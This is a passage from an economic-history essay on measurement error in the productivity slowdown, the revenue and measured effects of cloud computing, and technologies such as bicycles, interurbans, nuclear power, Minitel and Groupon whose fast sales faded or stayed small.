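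Syverson first compared 30 advanced economies. Productivity growth had slowed in 29 of them, from an average of 2.6% a year to 1.4%. If unmeasured digital services were the cause, the slowdown should have been larger where people used or produced more digital technology, but Syverson found no such relationship. The test is a little crude because it measured use by the share of households with broadband in 2007, which leaves out phones.

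Syverson then collected existing estimates of what consumers gained from the internet, most of which were below $150 billion a year. The largest came from valuing people's time. He assumed that the average person had 10.8 hours of leisure a day, worth $21.90 an hour, and added the value of that time to disposable income to get $128,400 a year. An earlier study had put the internet's value at up to 3% of this kind of total, or about $3,850 a person. He counted only people with broadband at home and subtracted the equivalent figure for 2004, which left $842 billion. Even on these generous assumptions, that was less than a third of the missing output.

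Another test is whether the industries that supposedly produced the unmeasured gains could have grown enough to account for them. Computer and electronics makers, software, media, telecommunications and computer services together made up 7.7% of GDP in 2004, and their real value added grew by about $545 billion by 2015. If they had also produced the missing $2.7 trillion, their output per worker would have had to rise by 363% in 11 years. Output per worker in durable goods manufacturing, which led the 1995–2004 boom, rose by 83%.

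Finally, Syverson compared GDP with gross domestic income. The two should be equal, but they are calculated from different data. If companies were paying staff to make things they gave away, income might exceed GDP. It did, by about 0.4% of GDP a year. But the gap had opened in 1998, during the boom, and the extra income went to profits instead of wages. This is the weakest of the four tests, since companies funded by advertising do get paid for their free services.

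Later choice experiments produced much larger values than the studies Syverson had collected. The total of $32,252 a user is well above the missing $8,400, but almost $26,000 of it comes from search and email, which were already common in 2004. The remaining $6,300 includes online shopping, which was not new either. Improvements in search since 2004 would add something, but the experiments did not measure how much.

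### Was the error growing?

As with the slowdown after 1973, measurement error could explain this slowdown only if the error had grown. Byrne and colleagues therefore corrected growth before and after 2004 for the errors they could quantify in equipment, software and intangible investment. The corrections added 0.49 points a year to labour productivity growth in 1995–2004 but only 0.18 points in 2004–14, which made the measured slowdown larger. The later correction was smaller mainly because the United States by then made much less of the equipment whose prices were mismeasured.

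They also found that growth had slowed in industries whose output is fairly easy to measure, such as manufacturing, utilities, and wholesale and retail trade. The shift towards services explained almost none of the slowdown.

Their treatment of free services is more open to dispute. They argued that an evening on Facebook is like an evening playing football with one's children. Both are valuable, but people produce the enjoyment with their own time, so it should not count towards business productivity. This is right for measuring how efficiently firms produce things, but it does not show whether people's lives improved. Still, the largest estimate they considered that valued free services by the time people spend on them would have added only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, against a slowdown of roughly 1.8 points.

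David Byrne later found more missing growth himself, in *Accounting for Innovations in Consumer Digital Services* (Byrne and Corrado, 2021). Byrne and Corrado treated phones, computers and televisions as capital that households own, and added the value of using them to GDP, much as statisticians already do for owner-occupied homes. They also measured internet access largely by data carried rather than by number of subscriptions. They estimated that consumers gained $2,330 per connected user per year between 2004 and 2017.

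These corrections reduced the slowdown in GDP growth after 2007 by 0.3 percentage points a year and the slowdown in business productivity growth by about 0.2. This is the best evidence that measurement error grew, but the error explains only a small part of the slowdown. The corrections may also be too large, because data traffic is an imperfect measure of value. For example, a video call uses far more data than a text message with the same news.

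Phones may even have made some workers less productive. Syverson speculated that people might be spending working hours on social networks. That would lower output per hour, but to reduce its growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, workers would have to waste about seven more minutes of each eight-hour day than they did the year before, which adds up to more than an hour a day after a decade.

### What phone revenue could and could not signal

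The productivity slowdown was mostly real, even though smartphones changed how people spent their days. Phone sales grew quickly without faster productivity growth, and their small share of GDP gave some reason to expect this. Even if the United States had made all its own phones, with sales at 0.6% of GDP and TFP in phone manufacturing growing 10% a year, the direct contribution to annual productivity growth would have been only 0.06 percentage points. A larger effect had to come from firms using phones to reorganise their work, and sales to households provided almost no information about how much firms were doing so.

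Revenue understated the gain in living standards because it left out most of the value of free services and fell when a phone replaced a camera. Collis has since applied the same kind of experiment to generative AI, and estimated that Americans gained $97 billion from it in 2024, when its American revenue was about $7 billion. That estimate has the same weaknesses as the earlier ones, but a large gap between value and revenue is plausible for any service that many people use for free.

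Smartphones were not a transformation in the strong sense on either view. The $1.29 trillion that Brynjolfsson, Collis and Liaqat estimated for the United States is about 5% of GDP. If all of it had been new since 2004, it would have added less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, whereas Britain's growth rate rose by 1.8 points during the industrial revolution.

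## Cloud computing's large revenue and small measured effect

Businesses buy most cloud computing, whereas households bought most smartphones, so one might expect cloud revenue to be a better guide to productivity than smartphone revenue. A cloud provider rents out computing power, data storage and software over the internet from its own data centres. The market in its present form began in 2006, when Amazon Web Services (AWS), a division of the online retailer, started renting out storage and then computers by the hour.

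Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2021) noted in *The Rise of Cloud Computing* that companies rented out computers long before cloud computing, selling time on shared mainframes from the 1950s until personal computers destroyed the business.

### Revenue before and after the AI boom

Amazon first published AWS's results in 2015, with figures going back to 2013. Analysts at the bank UBS had earlier guessed that AWS would take in about $500 million in 2010.

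| Year | AWS revenue, worldwide ($ billion) | Growth (%) | As a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.1 | – | 0.02% |
| 2014 | 4.6 | 49 | 0.03% |
| 2015 | 7.9 | 70 | 0.04% |
| 2016 | 12.2 | 55 | 0.06% |
| 2017 | 17.5 | 43 | 0.09% |
| 2018 | 25.7 | 47 | 0.12% |
| 2019 | 35.0 | 37 | 0.16% |
| 2020 | 45.4 | 30 | 0.21% |
| 2021 | 62.2 | 37 | 0.26% |
| 2022 | 80.1 | 29 | 0.31% |
| 2023 | 90.8 | 13 | 0.33% |
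| 2024 | 107.6 | 19 | 0.37% |
| 2025 | 128.7 | 20 | 0.42% |

The last column overstates American spending on AWS because many customers are abroad. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS revenue was 39% higher than a year earlier. Amazon (2026) put AWS's annualized run rate, the quarter's revenue multiplied by four, at $184 billion.

Microsoft and Google use "cloud" more broadly. Microsoft Cloud took in $63.9 billion that quarter, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), but only $33.2 billion of it came from Azure, the service that competes with AWS. Most of the rest came from subscriptions to office software and other business programs, and some came from LinkedIn. Google Cloud's revenue, which includes sales of Google's own office software to businesses, doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, according to Haranas's *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure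 Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (2026). The three companies' headline figures total $141 billion for the quarter, or $110 billion counting only Azure for Microsoft.

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates the world total on a narrower definition. It counts rented computing and storage, platforms for building software, and private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer. It leaves out finished programs such as office software. The early figures below come from reports of its estimates in Compare the Cloud's *Microsoft cloud revenue rising* and ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending surges 33% in Q3*, among others:

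| Third quarter of | World spending ($ billion) | Growth on a year earlier | Annualized, as a share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 4 | – | 0.02% |
| 2017 | 12 | over 40% | 0.06% |
| 2020 | 33 | 33% | 0.15% |
| 2022 | 57 | 24% | 0.22% |
| 2023 | 68 | 18% | 0.25% |
| 2025 | 107 | 28% | 0.37% |
| 2026 | 168 | 55% | 0.5% |

Other firms define the cloud market differently. Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Hits $102.6 Billion* puts the total for the third quarter of 2025 about 4% below Synergy's.

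Cloud spending grew most slowly in 2023. That October, Synergy Research Group's *AI Helps to Stabilize Quarterly Cloud Market Growth Rate* (2023) reported clear evidence that generative AI was starting to raise spending, and the growth rate has risen in every quarter since. The figures up to 2022 therefore show how cloud spending grew without generative AI. It grew by just under 40% a year from 2014 to 2022, passing 0.1% of world GDP in about 2019, 13 years after AWS opened, and reaching a little over 0.2% three years later. British railways, by comparison, had reached 1% of GDP after 14 years.

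AI accounts for perhaps a third of the current cloud market, by a rough calculation. If spending had kept growing by 18% a year after 2023, it would have reached about $112 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the actual figure was about 50% higher. AI's true share could be larger, since growth had been slowing before AI arrived. The recent totals may also count some money twice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud companies in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*), but it rents much of its own computing from Amazon and Google.

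### How much of the revenue is moved spending

A firm that rents computers no longer has to buy them. Suppose it used to spend $100 a year on servers, the machines that store its data and run its programs, and now gets the same service from a cloud provider for $70. Cloud revenue rises by $70, but the economy gains only $30, the value of the resources that the firm no longer needs. (If the provider makes an unusually large profit on the $70, the gain is larger, because the service costs even less to supply.)

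Much of the saving comes from sharing servers. Ten shops that each need ten servers on their busiest day and two on any other day would need 100 in total if each bought its own. A provider that serves all ten would need only 28, as long as no two shops are busiest on the same day.

In the twelve months to September 2022, customers spent $217 billion on cloud infrastructure, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Synergy*. If every $70 of that replaced $100 of older spending, the social saving was $93 billion, or 0.09% of world GDP. Spread over the 16 years since 2006, that is less than 0.01 percentage points of growth a year. The 30% saving is an invented figure, since nobody has measured the true average. Even if the cloud had halved costs, the saving would have been about 0.2% of world GDP.

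There is good evidence that firms replaced their own machines with cloud services. Byrne and colleagues cite an estimate that the value of servers sold to American firms fell by 11% a year from 2004 to 2016, or about 75% in total. The cloud cannot have caused all of this decline, which began two years before AWS opened. Firms were also learning to run several "virtual" machines on one physical server, so they needed fewer servers. *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*, by DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, finds that firms in Britain that adopted the cloud cut their IT investment per employee by 42%. Older firms accounted for this drop. Young firms showed no clear change, presumably because they had fewer servers to replace.

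Some cloud revenue came from customers who would not otherwise have bought servers. A start-up that could never have afforded a server room might rent a few machines and launch a product, and its gain could be many times what it paid. The formula leaves out such gains.

### How national accounts record the switch

National accountants count a firm's server purchases as investment, but they count its cloud fees as an intermediate input, which GDP leaves out. The cloud provider's equipment purchases still count as investment, but the provider needs less equipment than its customers would have bought themselves.

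As a result, the switch can lower GDP even when it makes the country better off. Suppose the firm spent its entire $100 a year on replacing worn-out servers, and the provider spends its $70 on $40 of new servers and $30 of staff and electricity. Investment in servers falls by $60. The $30 for staff and electricity isn't counted separately in GDP, because it is already part of the price of whatever the firm sells. Computing now takes $30 less of labour and other resources, which are used to make $30 of other goods. GDP is therefore $30 lower, although people have everything they had before and $30 of extra goods. GDP falls because it counts the replacement of worn-out equipment as output. Net domestic product, which subtracts wear and tear, rises by $30.

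A second problem is that large providers build many of their own servers. If Google buys chips and circuit boards and assembles them itself, statisticians may count the parts as intermediate inputs and never record a finished server. Byrne and colleagues suspected this because capital spending by the largest cloud companies grew 21% a year from 2010 to 2015, to about $50 billion, while official figures for IT investment stayed weak.

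They found that American IT service companies used $58.6 billion of electronic components in 2015 but sold no finished electronics. Valuing the missing equipment at the cost of its parts, they estimated that official figures left out $58 billion of investment, or 0.32% of GDP. Including it would have raised annual growth in IT equipment spending by about two percentage points from 2007 to 2015, but GDP growth by only 0.03 points. The valuation is cautious, since a finished personal computer sells for about four times the cost of its electronics, but even quadrupling the correction would raise GDP growth by only about 0.1 points.

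### Prices and quantities

Official statistics did not track cloud prices, so Byrne and colleagues used archived AWS web pages to collect the company's posted prices from 2009 onward. For rented computers and databases, they built hedonic (quality-adjusted) indexes, comparing only two neighbouring quarters at a time so that the value of each feature could change over the years. Storage needed no quality adjustment because a terabyte holds the same amount of data in any year.

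| AWS product | Price change to end of 2013 (% a year) | 2014–16 (% a year) | Whole period (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, from 2009 | −5.1 | −10.5 | −6.9 |
| Databases, from 2010 | −3.3 | −22.6 | −11.6 |
| Storage, from 2009 | −12.1 | −25.1 | −17.3 |

Prices stayed the same in most quarters and then fell sharply. In early 2014 AWS replaced most of its rental computers with much better ones at similar prices, so the index fell 28% in one quarter. Microsoft began posting its own cloud prices at about the same time, and Google followed later that year, so competition probably explains much of the change.

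AWS's revenue grew by 62% a year between 2014 and 2016. If all that revenue had come from rented computers, the amount of computing sold would have grown by about 80% a year. The closest Census Bureau category, which mixes cloud services with older kinds of data processing, grew by only 8% in 2015 and 10% in 2016.

The indexes use list prices and have no data on how much of each product customers bought. A customer who moved from hourly rental to a cheaper long-term contract would have seen a larger price drop than the indexes show. The rapid declines may not have lasted. According to *The Cloud's New Normal*, from the trade newsletter FinOps Weekly, the starting price of AWS's standard storage has not changed since December 2016, when the study's data end.

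### What happened to firms that adopted it

Firms that use the cloud tend to grow faster, but this may be because growing firms are more likely to adopt it. To isolate the cloud's effect, DeStefano and colleagues used the arrival of fibre broadband in Britain between 2009 and 2014. Fibre made it practical to upload large amounts of data, but only for firms near a telephone exchange, because beyond about a kilometre of cable it was hardly faster than the old service. Engineers had chosen the sites of the exchanges decades earlier, so a firm's distance from one was largely unrelated to its prospects.

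The researchers followed 8,251 firms, using data from 2008, 2013 and 2015. Fibre made a firm about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the cloud, and this effect shrank by about three points with each kilometre from the exchange. Among firms no more than ten years old in 2008, adoption raised employment by 14.3% a year and sales by 15.9% a year. After seven years, such a firm would have about two and a half times as many employees as it would have had without the cloud. The absolute increase was more modest, because the average young firm had fewer than 20 employees. Older firms that adopted the cloud did not grow, but they closed some sites.

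Fibre might have helped young firms in ways other than cloud adoption, so the researchers checked whether it also predicted online sales, staff training or the use of other business software. They found little sign that it did. They also found no difference in growth before fibre arrived. Their productivity result is less certain than their growth result. The published version found higher sales per worker in both age groups, but VoxEU's *Cloud computing and firm growth*, a summary of an earlier version, reported no significant effect.

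*Scaling Up to the Cloud* (2024) used a different method to study firms in France. It used lightning strikes, which damage equipment and interrupt broadband, to predict which firms would adopt the cloud. Adoption raised growth there too, and small firms benefited more than large ones.

### Why the gains barely appear in national productivity

DeStefano and colleagues estimated that the cloud adoption caused by fibre added about 4 percentage points to British employment growth between 2008 and 2015. Total employment grew by only 5% or 6% in those years, so the estimate implies that a broadband upgrade created most of the country's new jobs, which is hard to believe. The researchers acknowledged that the calculation ignores effects on the rest of the economy, and young firms must have taken many of their new workers and customers from rivals.

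Firms also take time to use the cloud well. In *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies*, Brand, Demirer and colleagues measured how fully nearly 100,000 firms used the processors they rented. Firms became 33% more efficient in their first year but took four years to reach a stable level, and divisions of the same company learned little from each other. In a market growing by 40% a year, a large share of spending at any time came from customers who were still learning.

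Size probably matters more than either of these. An industry that makes up 0.2% of world GDP and whose total factor productivity grows by 10% a year would directly add 0.02 percentage points to annual growth. No published growth account isolates the cloud, so its peak contribution is unknown. Byrne and Corrado looked for an effect in American data in 2017 and found little sign of one.

### Did the cloud make AI services possible?

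The cloud's main benefit may have come through later products. Uber, Netflix and Airbnb are common examples of businesses that relied on rented computing to grow quickly, and AI companies now sell their services from the same kind of data centre. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, argued in 2026 that customers want AI to run close to their data, most of which is already on AWS. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but if he is right, part of the cloud's effect will appear years later and in other industries' figures.

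How much credit the cloud deserves for AI depends on what would have happened without it. If AI services would have arrived two years later, the cloud deserves credit only for what AI contributed by arriving two years sooner. The British fibre rollout offers a possible test. Researchers could check whether firms that moved to the cloud early because they were near an exchange adopted AI sooner, and gained more from it, than similar firms farther away. Most firms now have fast connections, so any remaining difference would mainly reflect their earlier experience with the cloud.

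The cloud probably did more to get AI services started than it does to support their present growth, though nobody has estimated how much time it saved. OpenAI trained its early large models on Azure when it could not have paid for its own data centres. But much of the recent growth has come from new buildings full of specialised chips, and SpaceX joined Synergy's list of the ten largest providers without having had an older cloud business.

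## Technologies whose sales grew fast and then faded or stayed small

Railways, electricity, computers and cloud computing all kept their customers after their early years of fast growth. Most famous technologies did the same, so studying them cannot show how often fast early sales lead to transformation. Suppose the sales of 100 new technologies double every year for five years, and ten of them go on to transform the economy. A historian who studies only those ten will find fast early sales every time, but another technology whose sales grow as fast has only a one in ten chance of transforming the economy.

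Goldfarb and Kirsch faced the same problem when they studied stock market bubbles in *Bubbles and Crashes*. They pointed out that knowing what champion racehorses eat is no help unless the losers eat something different, so they examined 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, including some that never set off a bubble. But they chose from innovations that economists already considered important, so a product that sold fast and then vanished was unlikely to be included.

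Five technologies that faded or stayed small can show what stops a fast-growing industry, and whether there were signs of trouble in its sales figures beforehand. They also can't show how often fast-growing technologies succeed, because anyone who picks them already knows how they turned out.

### Bicycles in the 1890s

Early bicycles had one very large wheel and were dangerous to ride. The "safety" bicycle, with two equal wheels and air-filled tyres, made cycling practical for most people. Burr's *French Expansion, American Collapse 1890–1910* cites estimates that Americans bought 10,300 bicycles in 1885, almost 30,000 in 1890 and over 60,000 in 1892. Bikecult's *Bicycles and Automobiles in Selected Countries in Millions, 1985-88* puts output in 1896 at about 1.2 million, which implies that the market more than doubled each year, on average, from 1892.

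The census of manufactures recorded the industry's output near the start of the boom, after its peak and after the collapse:

| Census | Value of output ($ million) | Share of US GDP | Bicycles made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 2.6 | 0.02% | about 30,000 |
| 1900 | 31.9 | 0.2% | 1.18 million |
| 1905 | 5.2 | 0.02% | 250,000 |

Bicycle output grew by 29% a year in the first ten years and then fell by 84% over the next five. The industry's best year, probably 1896 or 1897, came between two censuses. If factories sold bicycles for about $50 each in 1896, which is a guess, they took in $60 million that year, or 0.4% of GDP.

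According to the newspaper report *Bicycles on the Wane*, 97 bicycle factories were left in 1905, and the number of wage earners had fallen by 81% since 1900.

Burr blamed this collapse on fashion. The French nobility took up cycling in 1893, rich Americans copied them the next year, and the American middle class followed in 1895. When the fashion passed, most people who wanted a bicycle already had one. Cycling kept growing in France, which Burr attributed partly to a smaller cultural gap between the rich and the working class. Cars did not cause the American collapse, since Americans had registered only about 55,000 motor vehicles by 1904, when millions already owned bicycles. Cars later pushed the remaining American cyclists off city streets.

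The census data on bicycles came too late to be a useful warning of the industry's decline. Census officials collected them in 1900 and published them two years later, after the market had collapsed, according to New York Public Library's *Will Bicycles Save the Human Race?* (2014). The officials had said that few other articles had brought about "so great a revolution in social conditions" as the bicycle, according to American Heritage's *Great Bicycle Craze*.

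British figures gave a better clue that bicycle sales could not stay so high. In 1896 British factories made about 750,000 bicycles, and the country had 1.5 million cyclists. If a bicycle lasted ten years, selling that many at home every year would eventually put 7.5 million in use, five times the number of cyclists and more than one for every five people. British makers could export some of the surplus, but American makers were exporting too.

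The capital of newly listed British cycle and tyre companies rose from £561,000 in 1895 to £17.4 million in 1896 (Wignall, *The Cycle Share Boom and the Humber Company Promotions of the 1890s*). A daily index of cycle shares that Quinn built from old newspapers rose by more than 260% between January and May 1896, but by the end of 1898 it had fallen 76% from its peak (*Technological Revolutions and Speculative Finance*, 2016).

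Dividends were also a poor signal. They averaged 18% of the shares' face value in May 1896, when the index peaked, but 1.4% in 1899. Of 134 companies that Quinn could trace, 113 no longer existed in their original form by 1910.

Many of the survivors had moved into other products. Dunlop made tyres for other vehicles, Triumph made motorcycles and Rover made cars. American Heritage notes that the leading US bicycle maker, Albert Pope, exhibited a car built in his bicycle works in 1899, and that the Wright brothers were bicycle mechanics before they built an aeroplane. Car makers also used the bicycle industry's ball bearings, steel tubing and air-filled tyres. Bicycle sales did not measure these contributions to other industries. Inventors would probably have developed cars without bicycles, but more slowly.

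### Electric interurban railways

Interurbans were electric railways that ran between towns, often along the road, with lighter cars and more frequent stops than steam trains. No continuous revenue series separates them from city trams, so mileage is the best yearly record. The United States had about 2,100 miles of interurban line in 1900, roughly 11,000 in 1908 and a peak of 15,580 in 1916. Mileage grew about 23% a year in the first eight years and 4% a year in the next eight. If each mile earned around $5,000 a year, which is plausible for the time, the industry took in about $78 million in 1916, less than 0.2% of GDP.

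The car was a better substitute for the interurban because it went from door to door at any hour on publicly funded roads, while an interurban company had to maintain its own track. The number of registered motor vehicles rose from 3.6 million in 1916 to 26.7 million in 1929. By 1940, companies had closed more than three-quarters of the interurban network.

The industry was weak before automobiles became common. Construction slowed sharply after 1908, when the country had only about 200,000 motor vehicles. Even in good years the companies earned only about 3% on their investment, because many lines served towns too small to fill the railcars. Anyone who compared receipts with the cost of the track could have seen this weakness, although mileage alone would have looked healthy for eight years after 1908.

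Some interurban companies also sold electricity to the towns on their routes, and that business outlived the trains. The interurban was one use of electricity, and its failure did not slow the spread of electric power. A product's decline can therefore be very weak evidence about the general-purpose technology behind it.

### Nuclear power orders

American electricity companies began ordering large nuclear reactors in earnest in the mid-1960s. They ordered 259 in total, 237 of them in these years:

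| Year | Reactors ordered | Year | Reactors ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 1972 | 38 |
| 1966 | 20 | 1973 | 42 |
| 1967 | 29 | 1974 | 28 |
| 1968 | 16 | 1975 | 4 |
| 1969 | 9 | 1976 | 3 |
| 1970 | 14 | 1977 | 4 |
| 1971 | 21 | 1978 | 2 |

Yearly orders for nuclear reactors grew sixfold between 1965 and 1973, or by 25% a year. Buyers later cancelled 124 reactors, including all 41 ordered after 1973. Orders had stopped before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which people often blame for the collapse.

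The Congressional Budget Office later calculated that plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice what their owners had expected, and that plants begun in 1974 and 1975 cost almost four times as much as expected.

Demand also fell short. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades, and companies planned for that to continue, but between 1973 and 1985 it grew by less than 3% a year. Use in 1985 was about 1,500 billion kilowatt-hours below the earlier trend, roughly the yearly output of 250 large reactors.

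Reactor orders were misleading until the end, since more were placed in 1973 than in any other year. An order was only a promise to pay over about a decade, and the buyer could withdraw. The first wave of orders was also misleading because General Electric and Westinghouse had sold about a dozen early plants at fixed prices to get the market started, and lost perhaps $1 billion on them. Those orders showed that companies wanted reactors at prices below what the plants cost to build.

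Yet nuclear power lasted. Companies finished more than 100 American reactors, which have supplied close to a fifth of the country's electricity since about 1990. Total electricity sales were about 3% of GDP at that time, so nuclear power's share was at most 0.6% of GDP. France built reactors much more steadily and gets most of its electricity from them.

### Minitel

Minitel was a small terminal with a screen and keyboard that connected to the French telephone network. The state telephone company gave it to households free from the early 1980s, at first to replace the paper directory. People soon used it to book trains, check bank accounts, order goods and chat with strangers. The company charged for most services by the minute through the phone bill and passed much of the money to the firms providing them.

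The number of Minitel terminals in France rose from 120,000 in 1983 to 5.6 million in 1990, or by 73% a year, and later reached about 9 million. Because the terminals were free, their growth reflected the state's budget as much as customers' demand, so revenue is a better measure. Revenue fell from €832 million in 1998, or about 0.06% of French GDP, to €206 million in 2005 and €30 million in 2010. The service closed in 2012.

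The internet replaced Minitel, which displayed only text and crude graphics. Most terminals received just 1,200 bits per second, and hardly anyone outside France could use the services. Private firms ran thousands of these services on their own computers, so the media historians Julien Mailland and Kevin Driscoll have objected to the usual description of Minitel as a closed system. But the network's owner still controlled the terminal, the billing and the pace of improvement, whereas anyone could introduce a better browser or a faster modem on the internet.

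Minitel's revenue was still large in 1998, four years after websites began selling advertising in the United States. US web revenue was an earlier sign of Minitel's decline than Minitel's own revenue. Minitel's main legacy was the experience people gained from working on it. Xavier Niel, for example, ran Minitel services before founding Free, one of France's largest internet providers.

### Groupon and daily deals

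Groupon, founded in Chicago in 2008, emailed subscribers a daily offer from a local business, such as a $50 restaurant meal for $25. It typically kept about half of what the customer paid, so the restaurant received about $12.50 for a $50 meal and hoped the customer would return and pay full price.

| Year | Groupon revenue, worldwide ($ million) | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 14.5 | – |
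| 2010 | 313 | 22-fold |
| 2011 | 1,610 | fivefold |
| 2012 | 2,334 | 45% |
| 2013 | 2,574 | 10% |
| 2014 | 3,192 | 24% |
| 2019 | 2,219 | – |
| 2024 | 493 | – |

Few companies have ever grown faster, but at its peak Groupon's worldwide revenue equalled only about 0.02% of US GDP.

Groupon's business was easy to copy, because a competitor needed only a website, a mailing list and salespeople. Hundreds of rivals appeared within two years. Many merchants were also unhappy. When Utpal Dholakia of Rice University surveyed 150 businesses that had run a Groupon offer, about a third had lost money on it and more than 40% did not want to run another.

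Groupon's accounts contained several warnings that were not visible in its total revenue. The company first reported revenue of $713 million for 2010, which included the merchants' share of each sale. After regulators objected, it counted only its own share, which gave the $313 million in the table. In 2011 it spent almost half its revenue on marketing. It also began reselling goods and counted the full price as revenue. Without those sales, its revenue fell from $1.88 billion in 2012 to $1.65 billion in 2013, even though total revenue rose.

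The shares, first sold to the public at $20 in November 2011, were below $3 a year later.

### How often do booms end in busts?

*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) comes closer to a base rate than any list of famous cases. The article, written for the newsletter Exponential View, summarises Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. About 200 of these had a boom that needed a physical buildout, such as track or power stations. Three in four of those booms ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

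Those figures depend on what counts as a boom and a bust, and the article does not state how large a rise or fall had to be. If a researcher identifies booms partly by the crashes that followed, the proportion ending in busts will be too high. Measuring from the peak also overstates what many investors lost. A share that rises from $100 to $300 and then falls by 58% ends at $126, so someone who bought at $100 still has a profit.

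Stricter definitions of a boom give a less gloomy picture. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) counts an industry as booming if its shares at least doubled in two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market, and gained at least 50% over five years, regardless of what happened next. It finds 52 booms in data for 1871 to 1938 and 48 in data from 1926 onward. Prices on average stayed roughly flat afterwards, though both crashes and further large gains became more likely.

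The two results are partly compatible. If half of the industries gained 50% after a boom and half lost 50%, the average would be flat even though half had crashed. An industry index also includes large, diversified companies, which lose less than firms that depend entirely on one new product. But the stricter study gives a better idea of the odds for someone in the middle of a boom, who does not know whether it has peaked.

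*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), by Alina Sorescu and three co-authors, tested for bubbles after 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. It found them in about 73% of cases, according to INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018). This is the share of innovations that had a bubble, so it doesn't confirm Warren and Gildea's "three in four" figure, which is the share of booms that ended badly. The innovating companies' shares also beat the market over the whole period from the start of the bubble to its end.

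### A bust for investors and the failure of a technology

None of these counts measures how often technologies fail. Warren and Gildea list British bicycle makers and American nuclear power as busts, although people still ride bicycles and reactors still supply electricity.

Radio is an even clearer case of a technology that kept spreading after share prices collapsed. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that shares in the Radio Corporation of America, the leading American radio company, rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. The number of American homes with a radio still more than doubled during the 1930s. Shares in Bell's telephone company halved between March 1883 and the summer of 1884, when the telephone had barely begun to spread. The railway mania also caused heavy losses for shareholders but left a lasting network.

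Minitel's disappearance caused no stock market crash, because a state monopoly had paid for it and investors could not buy shares in it. Investors did lose money on interurbans and Groupon, which also faded.

A technology may benefit from investment that loses money. Morck (2021) argued that firms normally spend too little on innovation, because society gains several times as much from research as the firm that pays for it. A mania can make up part of the shortfall. This argument fits earlier booms, which left cheap track and fibre for others to use, better than Groupon, whose marketing left little that anyone else could use.

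### What separated the faders from technologies that lasted

The three tests for a general-purpose technology are wide use, continued improvement and further inventions. The five cases did poorly on most of them:

| | Highest revenue as a share of GDP | Industries that used it | Improvement | Inventions built on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | about 0.4% | Few; mostly households | Slowed by 1898 | Many, in cars, motorcycles and aircraft |
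| Interurbans | about 0.2% | Transport | Little | Few |
| Nuclear power | at most 0.6% | Electricity supply | Costs rose | Few outside power generation |
| Minitel | about 0.06% (France) | Many | Little | Many services, nearly all French |
| Groupon | about 0.02% | Restaurants and other local services | Little | Few |

The most consistent difference between the technologies that lasted and those that faded is that the lasting ones kept improving. *The Modern Bicycle and Its Accessories*, a trade book from 1898, already described "tendencies toward fixity" in bicycle design. Bicycles kept getting cheaper, but a cheaper bicycle did the same job as before, whereas cheaper computing led firms to find new tasks for it. Nuclear power had a related problem. It produced the same electricity as coal, so a factory could do nothing new with it and gained only if it cost less.

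Minitel faded despite being widely used, as did the bicycle industry, even though many later technologies developed from the bicycle. The tests for a general-purpose technology are also hard to apply early. In 1902 electricity still looked like a product mainly for lighting, though income from motors was growing faster. Bicycle makers had no similar second market growing within their sales, and had to leave the bicycle business to find one.

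## How long the delay lasted across technologies, and why

Economists have estimated peak contributions for stationary steam engines, railways, electricity and information technology. Nobody has done so for online advertising, smartphones or the cloud, though their early sales grew faster:

| | First sale | What early customers bought | Early sales growth (% a year) | Passed 0.1% of GDP | Passed 1% of GDP | Peak contribution (points a year) |
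|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary steam, Britain | 1776 | Pumping for mines | 5 (1800–30) | before 1800 | about 1840 | 0.14 (1870–1910) |
| Railways, Britain | 1830 | Passenger travel | 16 (1843–50) | about 1833 | about 1844 | 0.26 (1850–70) |
| Electricity, US | 1882 | Lighting | 14 (1902–07) | about 1890 | about 1921 | about 1 (1919–29) |
| Information technology, US | 1951 | Clerical work | 20 (1951–60) | about 1960 | about 1980 | 1.79 (1996–2001) |
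| Online advertising, US | 1994 | Banner advertisements | 135 (1996–2000) | 2006 | not by 2025 | unknown |
| Smartphones, world | 1994 (iPhone 2007) | Household use | 31 (2010–16) | about 2010 | not by 2016 | unknown |
| Cloud computing, world | 2006 | Rented storage and computers | 40 (2014–22) | about 2019 | not by 2026 | unknown |

The sales columns for information technology cover computers, using IBM's revenue as a proxy for early growth, while the contribution also includes communication equipment. Smartphone growth is measured by the number of phones. Electricity's contribution includes large spillovers to the factories that used it, while the other estimates leave out spillovers.

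Each peak is an average over a period that researchers chose, so the delays are ranges:

| | From first sale to peak (years) | From 1% of GDP to peak (years) | From first sale to a contribution of 0.25 points (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary steam | 94–134 | 30–70 | never reached |
| Railways | 20–40 | 6–26 | 20–40 |
| Electricity | 37–47 | −2 to 8 | 17–37 |
| Information technology | 45–50 | 16–21 | 23–39 |

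A technology that keeps improving for decades will peak late even if it was useful early, so the time to peak can overstate the delay. Information technology took longer to peak than railways did, but it was already adding 0.68 points a year in 1974–90, far more than railways ever did. The last column therefore shows when each technology first added a quarter of a point a year. By that measure, railways, electricity and information technology all took roughly 20 to 40 years, and the ranges are too wide to rank them.

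Early sales growth does not predict the order either. Computer revenue grew fastest of the four, but computers took the second longest to peak, after stationary steam. But the growth rates cover different stages of each industry's development, and four cases are too few to establish a pattern.

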